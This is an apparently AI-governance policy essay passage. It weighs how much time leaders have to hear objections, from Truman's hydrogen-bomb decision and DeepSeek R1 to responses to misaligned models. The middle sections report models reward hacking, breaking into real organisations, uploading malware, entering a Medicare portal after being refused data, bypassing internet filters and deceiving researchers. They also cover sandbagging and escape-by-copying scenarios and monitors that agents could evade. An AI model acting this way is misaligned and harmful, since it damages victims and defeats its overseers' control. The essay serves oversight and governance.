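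The commission's memorandum has a section on why Truman needed to decide early, which gives two reasons. McMahon's committee was likely to act within weeks, and leaks and inflammatory speeches would shape the public debate if the president did not speak first. Politics in Washington imposed this deadline, and the section gives no date for a Soviet bomb. Elsewhere, the memorandum gives a technical reason to hurry. The United States would have to act vigorously straight away to be reasonably sure of having the bomb as soon as a determined Soviet Union could.

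### What a longer review would have cost

The commission thought a hydrogen bomb would take at least three years, and Oppenheimer's committee put the chance of success within five years at better than even. If the Soviet Union had already started, each week of American delay would, in the worst case, have added a week to a Soviet lead. An extra eight weeks of review therefore carried a real but modest risk, because for eight weeks the Soviet Union might have had a hydrogen bomb while the United States had many atomic bombs but no hydrogen bomb.

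The delay probably did almost no harm, because nobody yet knew how to build a thermonuclear bomb. Los Alamos (1950), the laboratory responsible for the weapon, reported that in August 1950 it was still impossible to say whether any such weapon was feasible. The design that worked used radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fuel, an idea Coffey dates to December 1950. The United States tested a bomb of this type 33 months after Truman's decision. The Soviet Union tested a smaller, different kind of thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a comparable two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after the American test.

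An eight-week delay would have used up only a small part of a three-year lead, even if it had also pushed back the new design. The delay might have done that, because the decision brought in the people who found the flaws in the old design, and Los Alamos did complain of a severe shortage of staff. Truman could not have known about the lead, and he had just learned that his analysts had misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by almost four years. His uncertainty is the best argument for his haste, but it supports starting work early, to insure against another wrong estimate, more than it supports deciding before Lilienthal could answer the Joint Chiefs.

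Historians disagree about whether a refusal would have mattered. Coffey thinks it would have changed little, since the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb and a Soviet success would have prompted an American crash programme. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled advisers had been basically correct. Both views allow for a longer review, because if the United States could have refused and caught up later, it could also have spent another two months deciding.

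Truman's first order was also narrower than it sounded. In a letter to Lilienthal, catalogued as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible. In public, he said only that work on it would "continue" (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). The secret order for an all-out effort followed in early March, according to The New York Review of Books. The argument could have been reopened in the weeks between, but by then newspapers had reported that Truman had ordered the bomb, and retreating would have been hard.

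### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 a rival's breakthrough surprised Washington again, this time in AI. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, and let anyone download it. DeepSeek reported scores close to those of o1, the best model OpenAI had then released. A month earlier, DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run of V3, the model R1 was built on, at about $5.6 million, a small fraction of what people assumed American companies were spending.

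Investors reacted a week later. Shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17 per cent on Monday 27 January, cutting the company's market value by almost $600 billion. They rose by about half that percentage the next day. The facts that prompted the sell-off had been available for between a week and a month, so most of the delay was a detection lag.

President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day of the fall, but he did not have to order anything that day. Official responses came more slowly. Italy's data protection authority blocked the DeepSeek app on 30 January, and Australia banned it from government devices on 4 February. In mid-April, 12 weeks after the release, a committee of the US House of Representatives published a report on DeepSeek, and the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed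 to comply with earlier export rules. In July the administration said it would allow those sales again. The bans on government devices were stopgaps, but the export restriction had larger consequences, and officials had ample time to hear from people who thought it would hurt American companies or do little to slow China.

Later evidence made the breakthrough look smaller than it had on 27 January. The $5.6 million left out research, failed experiments and the purchase of chips, as DeepSeek had itself explained. At the end of September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models trailed the best American ones, particularly in software engineering and cybersecurity. (The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry.)

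Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reaches a similar view with an index that combines scores from dozens of tests. An improved version of R1 from May 2025 scores 142, the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released three months earlier. OpenAI's o3, from April, scores 147, but its uncertainty range overlaps with R1's, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI finds that every model to top its index since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. R1 nearly caught up, impressively and cheaply, but China had not taken the lead, and a president who treated 27 January as the day America fell behind would have been mistaken.

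### How often the lead changes hands

The lead among individual models changes often. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place on its index between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for 352 days, and no model since has led for 100 days.

Companies have kept the lead for longer than seven weeks, and American companies as a group have kept it throughout. The seven-week figure is shorter because Epoch counts models, so a company that replaces its own leading model starts a new lead. OpenAI's o1-mini and then o1, for example, held first place for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any increase in the index score as a change of leader, though some increases were too small to be statistically meaningful. The figure therefore doesn't show that a lead is worth very little, or that seven weeks is all the time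 anyone has.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a better idea of how long an advance stays exclusive. From January to May 2026, the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or six on a stricter test. Epoch warns that both figures may be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best systems.

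In the same data, the top score rose by 11.3 points in the 37 weeks between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that rate, a developer that stopped work for four weeks would fall roughly 1.2 points behind, while Epoch's uncertainty about GPT-5.5 Pro's score spans 12 points. If a government spent four weeks considering its response while its developers kept working, they would fall behind by less.

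These figures are of little use for judging a breakthrough in one dangerous skill. A model might rank third on a broad index and still be the first that could find flaws in a power grid's software, and a few days' warning would then be valuable to the grid's operators. The figures also describe a period in which those behind could catch up by ordinary research. They may no longer be able to if the leader's AI begins to do the research.

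### If AI speeds up AI research

The strongest argument for urgency has five steps. First, AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Second, the improved systems do that work better, so progress speeds up. Third, the acceleration continues despite the shortage of chips for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Fourth, rivals can't copy or steal the advances fast enough to keep pace, so the lead grows. Fifth, the leader turns its advantage into military or economic power before a slower government can respond. The scenario *AI 2027* dramatises the result as a choice between pausing and racing.

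An invented calculation shows what this would do to the value of time. Suppose a developer's AI doubles in capability in 12 months and each later doubling takes 70 per cent as long as the one before. After n doublings the time elapsed, in months, is

40 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ).

The table shows how far ahead a developer would be of a rival on the same path who started later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's advantage with a four-month lead | Leader's advantage with a two-week lead |
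|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 times | 3% |
| 24 | 1.5 times | 6% |
| 36 | 3.8 times | 26% |

With steady doubling every 12 months, a two-week lead would always be worth 3 per cent. Under acceleration it is worth about the same at first and much more near the end. So even if the argument is right, a fortnight spent hearing objections costs little early on. It becomes expensive later, which is a reason to hold the argument now. (The formula has capability becoming infinite at 40 months, so something must break the pattern before then, and where it breaks matters more than the exact numbers.)

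There is now considerable evidence for the first step. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September it said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the September ratings, and it sells the product it was rating, so outside checks would be welcome. More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also published a paper in September. Some tentative extrapolations in it suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*.

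The next two steps have less support. Writing code is only part of research. If coding took 40 per cent of a team's time and AI reduced that to nothing, the team would work about 1.7 times as fast, and it would still have to wait for chips to run its experiments. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the newest models may do better, but the rejections suggest that judging which results are sound was still a bottleneck in mid-2026.

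Epoch's data allow a rough check on the fourth step. If the leader were pulling away, leads should be getting longer. Through June 2026, no other model's lead had come near GPT-4's 352 days. Open models, however, lagged by four months in early 2026, up from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. That increase fits the argument, but it is small and has other possible causes, such as developers' access to chips. The data would not capture a lead that existed only inside a company.

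The most worrying possibility for governments is that officials could watch public releases closely and still learn late that a rival's laboratory had automated its research. The delay would leave them little time to decide, and debating faster would help little. Better intelligence and a requirement that domestic developers report how much of their research AI is doing would give ministers more time than excluding advisers from meetings.

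### The danger of race rhetoric

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of AI, argue in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is itself dangerous. It can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes other countries look like threats and crowds out careful thought about what AI is for. It can also help start a real race, in which developers skimp on safety to stay ahead. If somebody wins that race, power may be concentrated in whoever was least careful.

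The first risk affects advisers most directly. Once a leader describes a situation as a race, an adviser who asks for two weeks seems willing to lose it. The description can also be wrong. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. Investors called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, although American models were still ahead.

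But the critique does not show whether a particular race exists. The Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb in 1949, and gentler language in Washington would not have stopped it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote before the recent evidence that AI can do much of a developer's engineering, which makes the fear of a lasting lead more reasonable than it was in 2018. Their argument is most useful as a reason to demand evidence. A minister who claims a rival is about to win should be able to say what the rival has built, how far ahead it is and what it could do with the lead.

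### Deciding this week and working fast for years

Some pressure to compete is real and lasts for years, but it rarely requires a government to make a particular decision within days. In 1949, supporters of the hydrogen bomb had good reasons to think the United States might need to work hard on it for three years or more, but none of those reasons depended on whether Truman decided in January or March 1950.

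Governments can also begin useful work before they settle the main question. Oppenheimer's committee recommended promptly starting a project to produce neutrons, which had several uses, including making tritium for the proposed hydrogen bomb. The majority insisted that the reactors were not a step towards the bomb, but having them would have shortened the work if Truman had later decided to build it. Henry Smyth, one of the three commissioners who opposed the bomb, noted that deciding to hold back was easier to reverse than deciding to go ahead at full speed.

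Suppose a government learns today that a rival's developer has automated most of its research. In the first week, it could tighten security at its own AI companies to keep the rival from stealing their models, ask its intelligence services to check the claim, and reserve chips and electricity for a larger programme. It could start all of this while its advisers spend three weeks debating whether to race, negotiate or restrict exports. Three weeks may well be too little time to decide whether to sabotage the rival's data centres, because the rival could retaliate and the government couldn't undo the attack.

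If a race lasts years, leaders also have time to appoint critics, give them access to the secret evidence, and schedule a session every few months for them to argue for changing course. Truman's advisers had no such scheduled session after January 1950, and in his letter to Lilienthal he barred officials from releasing further information about the bomb without his approval.

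## How quickly must leaders act on evidence that a model is misaligned?

A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. How soon leaders must act on evidence of misalignment depends mainly on what the model can access and whether anyone can still switch it off.

A *contained* model runs inside its developer's systems and can't affect anything outside them. A model *in use* can reach real systems, whether it is working for customers or taking a test with a live internet connection, but its developer can still stop it. A model is *outside its developer's control* if it keeps running when the developer tries to stop it, or runs where the developer can't find it.

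| Situation | A day's delay | A week's delay | A month's delay | Cost of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying test on a contained model | At most a day of training to discard | A week of training to discard | The fault may reach later models or a release | Slower research and a later release |
| Misconduct by a model in use | The model may repeat it, and victims don't know | Others may use stolen passwords | Victims may have lost the logs and backups they need | Users or researchers lose the model for a while |
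| Model outside its developer's control | Copies may spread | Engineers may no longer be able to trace every copy | Regaining control may mean shutting down whole networks | From almost nothing to loss of life |

A model may move down this table without anyone noticing. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models they had thought were contained had broken into other organisations' systems. After a worrying test, engineers should therefore first check that the containment works. Pausing the model while they check usually causes little disruption.

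The next table gives the main cases from July 2026 onwards.

| Case | Began | Developer knew | Others told | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | Victims on 27 July, the public on 30 July | Anthropic had resumed the tests by 31 August |
| OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | Australia accepted plans for new rules on 10 November |
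| OpenAI's August training pause | After the Hugging Face attack in July | 20 July | 18 August | The largest delayed run started on 28 August |
| OpenAI research model gets online | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September | Training resumed on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra fails internal tests | Not published | By 28 September | 28 September, through the press | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

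### Worrying results from contained models

Developers often find signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in artificial environments and earns rewards for success. Some models learn to *reward hack*, or earn the reward without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how staff saw this in February while training Mythos Preview. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a version saved three days earlier, fixed the environments and resumed training.

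If leaders had argued for two hours about whether to discard those three days, they would have lost at most two hours of training, whereas a month of hesitation while training continued would have wasted a month's work and might have let the fault become more serious. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that models had cheated in or could have cheated in. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model without this training did not misbehave as much. These were only simulations, and Anthropic ran them itself, but they suggest that some faults get worse if a developer leaves them alone.

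Anthropic has also paused for longer. By spring, its teams were producing environments faster than staff could vet them, and in April the company froze changes to environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use. No incident had become public and no law required the freeze, so the company could choose when to start it and how long it would last.

OpenAI paused on a larger scale in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have a critical level of hacking ability. That evidence concerned the model's abilities, not its aims. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. It held back its largest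 planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. GPT-6 Astra still came out early in September. OpenAI admits to "great cost and delays" in meeting its new security standards but gives no total. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 17 to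 47 days after GPT-6.1 was due, depending on the planned day in October.

The October deadline came from OpenAI's release schedule, not from anything the model was doing. Once OpenAI let the date pass, its leaders had seven weeks to prepare a replacement. They also had to consider rivals, since GPT-6.2 appeared days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Competition makes long delays damaging, but OpenAI's experience suggests that a leading company can survive a delay of a few weeks.

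Companies are less willing to stop for months on their own. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says the problem is that each company can slow its own work but not its competitors'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in September when he called for the industry to slow down together. This is a good reason to coordinate long pauses, but it doesn't justify refusing to spend a day listening to the researchers who ran a worrying test.

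### Misconduct by a model that its developer can stop

Anthropic discovered security breaches by its own models because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look. Two days after OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to break into invented companies on a sealed network. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, the network was connected to the internet, and three Claude models used the connection to break into real organisations.

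Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on Thursday 23 July, the day the review began, and had identified all three breaches by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic told the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed the breaches. The attacks were over by then, but one model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so the victims had reason to want to be told before the weekend.

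Another model, Mythos 5, had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 computers. Mythos 5 then used passwords stolen from one of those computers to get further into a security company's systems. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the upload during that hour, so nobody there could have discussed what to do. But the test runs involved in the breaches each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an alarm when a model first reached the internet would probably have left time to stop it. Anthropic has since built a monitor that blocks such an action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

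Anthropic published its account six days after it found the three breaches, and mistakenly described them mainly as operational failures by models that believed they were in a simulation. It changed its view after a fuller assessment, in which researchers reran the models from points in the original attacks and changed the evidence each model saw. Mythos 5 still attacked when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs, and that its wish to disclose quickly limited the first analysis.

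Anthropic had good reason to publish the facts quickly, because other developers needed to check their own tests. But it didn't need to explain the models' behaviour on the same day. Ten minutes would have been enough for a sceptical colleague to ask how anyone knew what a model believed, and the company could have left the explanation open for a few weeks.

The quick review also missed a set of test runs, which Anthropic found in August. They included a fourth breach, from January, that had gone unnoticed for at least six months. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

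After the breaches, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install live monitoring and strengthen its test environments. By the end of August, both kinds of hacking test and most of the training were running again. The models had finished their attacks months earlier, so the pressure to act in July came from OpenAI's disclosure and the publicity around it, which was useful here because it made Anthropic investigate.

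OpenAI faced less pressure to report what one of its agents had done in Australia. The agent was researching public spending on medicines when a government service refused it some data. It then entered an old portal run by Services Australia, the social services agency, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files about Medicare, the public health system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States).

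Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, 54 days later, while reviewing what its models had done in training, and had documented it by the next day. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by writing to a general address for reporting security flaws, which staff check once a day. Australian officials saw the message on 11 September, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

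| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI found it | 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI told the government | 30 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office heard | About nine days |

OpenAI might have needed a few days to confirm what had happened, but it had a written record by 12 August and waited another 29 days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, in early September, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If Altman already knew about the breach, he missed an easy chance to mention it.

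The harm turned out to be small. The data were aggregate statistics, the government believes that the agent did not obtain personal information, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor. But neither OpenAI nor Services Australia could have been sure of that in June. OpenAI knew about the breach for 30 days before the agency did, and during that time the agency had no warning that its old portal was open to intruders. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says that attackers now exploit a newly discovered flaw in about 10 hours, which makes 30 days a very long time to leave the agency uninformed.

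OpenAI was much faster in a later case in New South Wales, telling the state government within 48 hours that one of its agents had entered a database of crime statistics. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, credited live monitoring when he testified to a parliamentary committee in October. Monitoring can explain why the company found the breach sooner, but telling the state promptly was also a decision, one OpenAI could have made in August without any new technology.

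On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case. They include a deadline for reporting breaches, and companies that meet it can expect some protection from penalties. The government had yet to say how long companies would have. Even if the deadline were one day, advisers could still argue about why the model did it after the first report was filed, because that report needs to contain only what happened and whom it affected.

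OpenAI paused training for the second time after a model got online against its instructions. The Press Trust of India reported in September, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, that an agent in a training run had slipped past an internet filter on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had paused all other training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and OpenAI fixed them before training resumed on 1 October, after a pause of at least six days. The pressure to act came from the model's behaviour, since other agents might have used the same gap if training had continued.

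### When nobody can switch the model off

In each of these cases, the developer could stop the model once it knew what was happening. Decision-makers would have much less time if a model had copied itself to computers they didn't control, or if hospitals and power companies could no longer work without it. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out of its test environments in the first three breaches.

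Researchers have begun to write plans for such an emergency, including one that Somani and colleagues at RAND published in 2025. Its definition of loss of control covers situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" (quoted in Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026). The plan emphasises readiness within organisations and coordination among many of them. Coordination is slow unless people have agreed beforehand whom to call, so the plan depends heavily on preparation.

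In the same year, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a "playbook" that grades a loss of control by how severe it is and how long it lasts. It concentrates on limits that developers can set in advance on where a model works, what tools it has and what it may do without permission. Companies that set such limits early are less likely to face emergency decisions about a model later.

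Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is more specific about who should act. He separates accidents, such as several AI systems competing for electricity until supplies run short, from cases where a model deliberately works against human control. For accidents, he wants automatic circuit-breakers like those on stock exchanges. Against a hostile model, he wants officials to authorise a planned series of increasingly strong steps and keep each in place until they have verified that the danger is over. The mildest steps include closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. More serious incidents could require shutting down networks or data centres. In the worst case, officials would cut off power and accept catastrophic harm to prevent human extinction.

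This division of authority is sensible, but it depends on officials being able to tell an accident from hostility. Gruetzemacher's framework doesn't cover detection and verification, which would probably take longest. Anthropic needed weeks to revise its view of Mythos 5, even with full records of what the model had done. Officials should therefore be able to take the mild steps before they know which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher also warns that some incidents could move faster than people can decide, and a circuit-breaker for those would have to work without human judgement.

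Suppose a model tries to escape by copying its files, which total 2 terabytes, to a rented server over a connection that carries 1 gigabit per second. The transfer would take about 4 hours and 27 minutes. If an alarm reaches the security team after half an hour, the team has almost four hours left. It should still cut the connection before debating what to do, because it can do so within a minute and restore the connection later. If the company has capped outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than 44 hours. Anthropic goes further and blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

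The problem becomes harder once a copy is running elsewhere. Suppose the number of copies starts at one and doubles every 12 hours, and investigators, with help from cloud companies, can trace and remove up to 20 at once. There are 16 copies after 48 hours and 32 after 60. A developer that learns of the escape after one day has at least another day to remove them all, but one that learns after three days faces 64 copies, which is too many to remove. Real copies would probably spread more slowly, because each copy of a large model needs expensive chips. Even removing every visible copy might not be enough, because a hostile model could leave dormant ones that start up after officials relax.

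Security staff would need authority to remove copies without waiting for ministers, who would have to decide on much more destructive measures. Gruetzemacher cites an analysis by Michael Vermeer of RAND of global options that include shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Either could kill people who depend on the equipment it disabled. A minister would need to hear from engineers who doubted that such a measure would work, and from doctors who could estimate the deaths. In the example above, the day spent removing copies would give the minister time to consult them.

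If a model is embedded in an essential service, the time available depends mostly on whether the service can run without it. An electricity company that has kept staff trained to balance supply by hand might switch off its AI in half an hour. If the company dismissed those staff two years ago, switching off the AI might cause blackouts. Its leaders could then have to choose between risking blackouts and leaving a dangerous model running, with no time to consult anyone. They could avoid this by keeping an older model or a manual system ready and practising the switch. Gruetzemacher recommends investing in this kind of resilience partly because officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable.

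### The decision in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes leaders who must respond to evidence of misalignment during an AI race. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any person, to develop its successor. Researchers notice that measurements of Agent-4's internal activity often pick up themes of deception and AI takeover. When they add random noise to the model, it does better at some safety research, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. This evidence isn't proof, but a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to carry on or slow down while a Chinese competitor is about two months behind.

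Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote an ending for each choice. If the committee carries on, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and its successors eventually kill almost everyone. If the committee slows down, it first cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. Investigators can then follow what the copies tell one another, and they find enough evidence to shut the model down.

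The urgency in the scenario comes from the assumption that Agent-4 makes research about 50 times as fast as it would be with people alone, so a week brings almost a year of ordinary progress. A competitor that got two months ahead at that pace might gain a lasting military advantage. If AI only doubled the speed of research, two months would bring four months of ordinary progress, and losing them would be painful but probably not decisive. The urgency also depends on the assumption that the competitor would not stop if it found similar evidence about its own model.

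Even under both assumptions, the committee has time to hear objections. If OpenBrain stopped completely for two weeks while its competitor continued, it would still have almost seven weeks of its two-month lead. It could lose that lead in a slowdown lasting several months, and the committee might reasonably want a plan for that before agreeing to such a slowdown. In the second ending, the American government gains time by giving OpenBrain the computing power of other American companies.

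Agent-4 is a more immediate danger, because every day it works on its successor gives it another chance to sabotage that work. The committee could take Agent-4 off the project the same evening and debate the longer slowdown over the following two weeks. The competitor's progress would justify setting a deadline for the debate, but not leaving Agent-4 on the project until then.

### When waiting for proof is the danger

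Calls for more discussion can also help a leader who wants to keep using the model. In most of the cases above, a doubting adviser would have wanted a pause, and the easiest way to prevent a pause is to ask for better evidence while the model keeps running. Chin and colleagues list paralysis in decision-making and slow reactions among the ways people can lose control.

Evidence of misalignment is often ambiguous enough to be dismissed. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, and so left those environments in training for too long. It also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

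A simple calculation shows why waiting can be a trap. Suppose that pausing a model during testing for two weeks costs $40 million, and that continuing with a misaligned one would cause $2 billion of harm that the pause would prevent. The pause is worth its cost if the probability of misalignment is above

40 ÷ 2,000,

or 2 per cent. A year later hospitals and banks depend on the model, and the same pause costs $1 billion. The possible harm has grown as well, to $10 billion. The threshold is now 10 per cent, five times as high, so evidence that would have justified a pause during testing may no longer be enough.

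These figures are invented, and real leaders would have to guess all of them. If they imagined a large enough catastrophe, almost any odd result would justify a pause, and a developer that paused for every one would never finish training a model. Investigations are also expensive. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports an outside estimate that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. A company therefore has to choose which warnings to act on, and it will sometimes ignore one that mattered.

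A company can reduce the danger by pausing the model while people argue and setting a date to decide whether to restart it. Because the model stays off in the meantime, those who want more evidence have a reason to collect it quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that developers publish how long they take to build a system and to check it. If a company builds a new model in two months but needs three to investigate a warning about the last one, its leaders will keep making decisions before the evidence arrives.

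Someone also has to check the decision to restart. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Waiting for them to do so would have lengthened the September pause and let outside critics object before training resumed.

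## How can a real deadline be told from one meant to shut out objections?

A leader who says there is no time for objections is usually claiming that something vital is in danger and that the danger justifies skipping the usual procedure. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde study such claims in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which sets out *securitization theory*. A speaker makes what they call a *securitizing move* by presenting an issue as an existential threat to something that people want to survive, such as a state or an economy, and claiming permission to deal with it outside the normal rules. The audience, which might be a parliament, a cabinet or a company's board, can accept or refuse the move. If it refuses, the normal rules still apply.

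A persuasive move typically includes an existential threat, a point of no return, which is a deadline, and a way out. A minister who says that AI could damage the banks invites a debate. By adding that the banks will fail on Monday unless the cabinet acts tonight, the minister asks the cabinet to skip that debate.

Buzan and his co-authors generally prefer to return issues to ordinary politics. They study how people come to treat something as a threat, and deliberately leave aside whether it is one. This is sensible for studying persuasion, but an adviser needs to know whether the banks will fail on Monday. Critics such as Thierry Balzacq have also found the theory vague about who the audience is. In a fast crisis, the audience may be three or four people whose jobs depend on the speaker.

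*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, applies similar ideas to AI, drawing on the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19. The study concludes that framing determines whether people understand an incident as "an isolated failure or a bigger threat requiring an exceptional response". If they see a bigger threat, they accept a wider range of measures, and a few officials can often bypass those who could normally block them. British policymakers, for example, framed COVID-19 as a security threat, which let them use resources they could not otherwise have used.

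A head of government could have described the attack on Hugging Face as a security failure at two technology companies, or as an assault on the country's industry by machines that nobody controlled. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the second would have made emergency powers much easier to justify.

Wilkinson and colleagues mostly see such moments as an opportunity. They think a crisis could "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes" and make agreement possible in international talks on AI, which are deadlocked. They also warn that the opportunity passes once attention shifts. This gives reformers their own reason to hurry, so an adviser should question their deadlines as closely as anyone else's.

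Chatham House recommends that governments write emergency powers in advance, with defined conditions for using them and scrutiny by courts, to prevent abuse. A leader who has to show that a written condition has been met can't declare a crisis at will. But the conditions have to be specific, because one such as "a serious risk to public order" would restrain hardly anyone.

### Pretext, misjudgement and opportunism

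A leader who uses a deadline as a pretext knows there is time to hear objections but says there isn't. A leader who is sincerely mistaken believes the deadline is real, perhaps because an official gave a range of dates and the leader remembered the earliest. An opportunist faces a real deadline and uses it to push through something that could wait.

An adviser should respond differently in each case. A leader who has made an honest mistake may welcome a better estimate of the time left. An opportunist's adviser can support the urgent measure and ask that the rest be considered separately. If the deadline is a pretext, the adviser may have to appeal to someone else, such as a board or a legislature. The three cases are hard to tell apart during a crisis, and a leader's motives may be mixed. Even the study of 81 crises described earlier recorded how urgent policymakers thought a crisis was,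 not whether they were right.

### Five tests

An adviser can ask five questions without knowing the leader's motive.

| Question | Answer that suggests a real deadline | Answer that suggests an imposed one |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the deadline? | Nobody: it follows from a missile's flight time or a bank's remaining cash | The leader, or a company's release schedule |
| What happens if it passes? | A named option disappears or serious harm begins | Somebody sets a new date |
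| Is there a holding action? | No, or staff have already taken it | Yes, and the leader rejects it without a good reason |
| Did earlier time go unused? | The leader has only just learned of the problem | The leader knew for weeks and consulted nobody |
| Who has been heard? | Nobody yet, or both sides briefly | People who agree, but not those who object |

The answers about consequences and holding actions show whether there is time. The other answers help explain why a leader says there isn't, but they can mislead. A deadline imposed by a kidnapper may still be deadly, and staff still need to leave a burning factory even if its owner ignored the fire inspector for a year.

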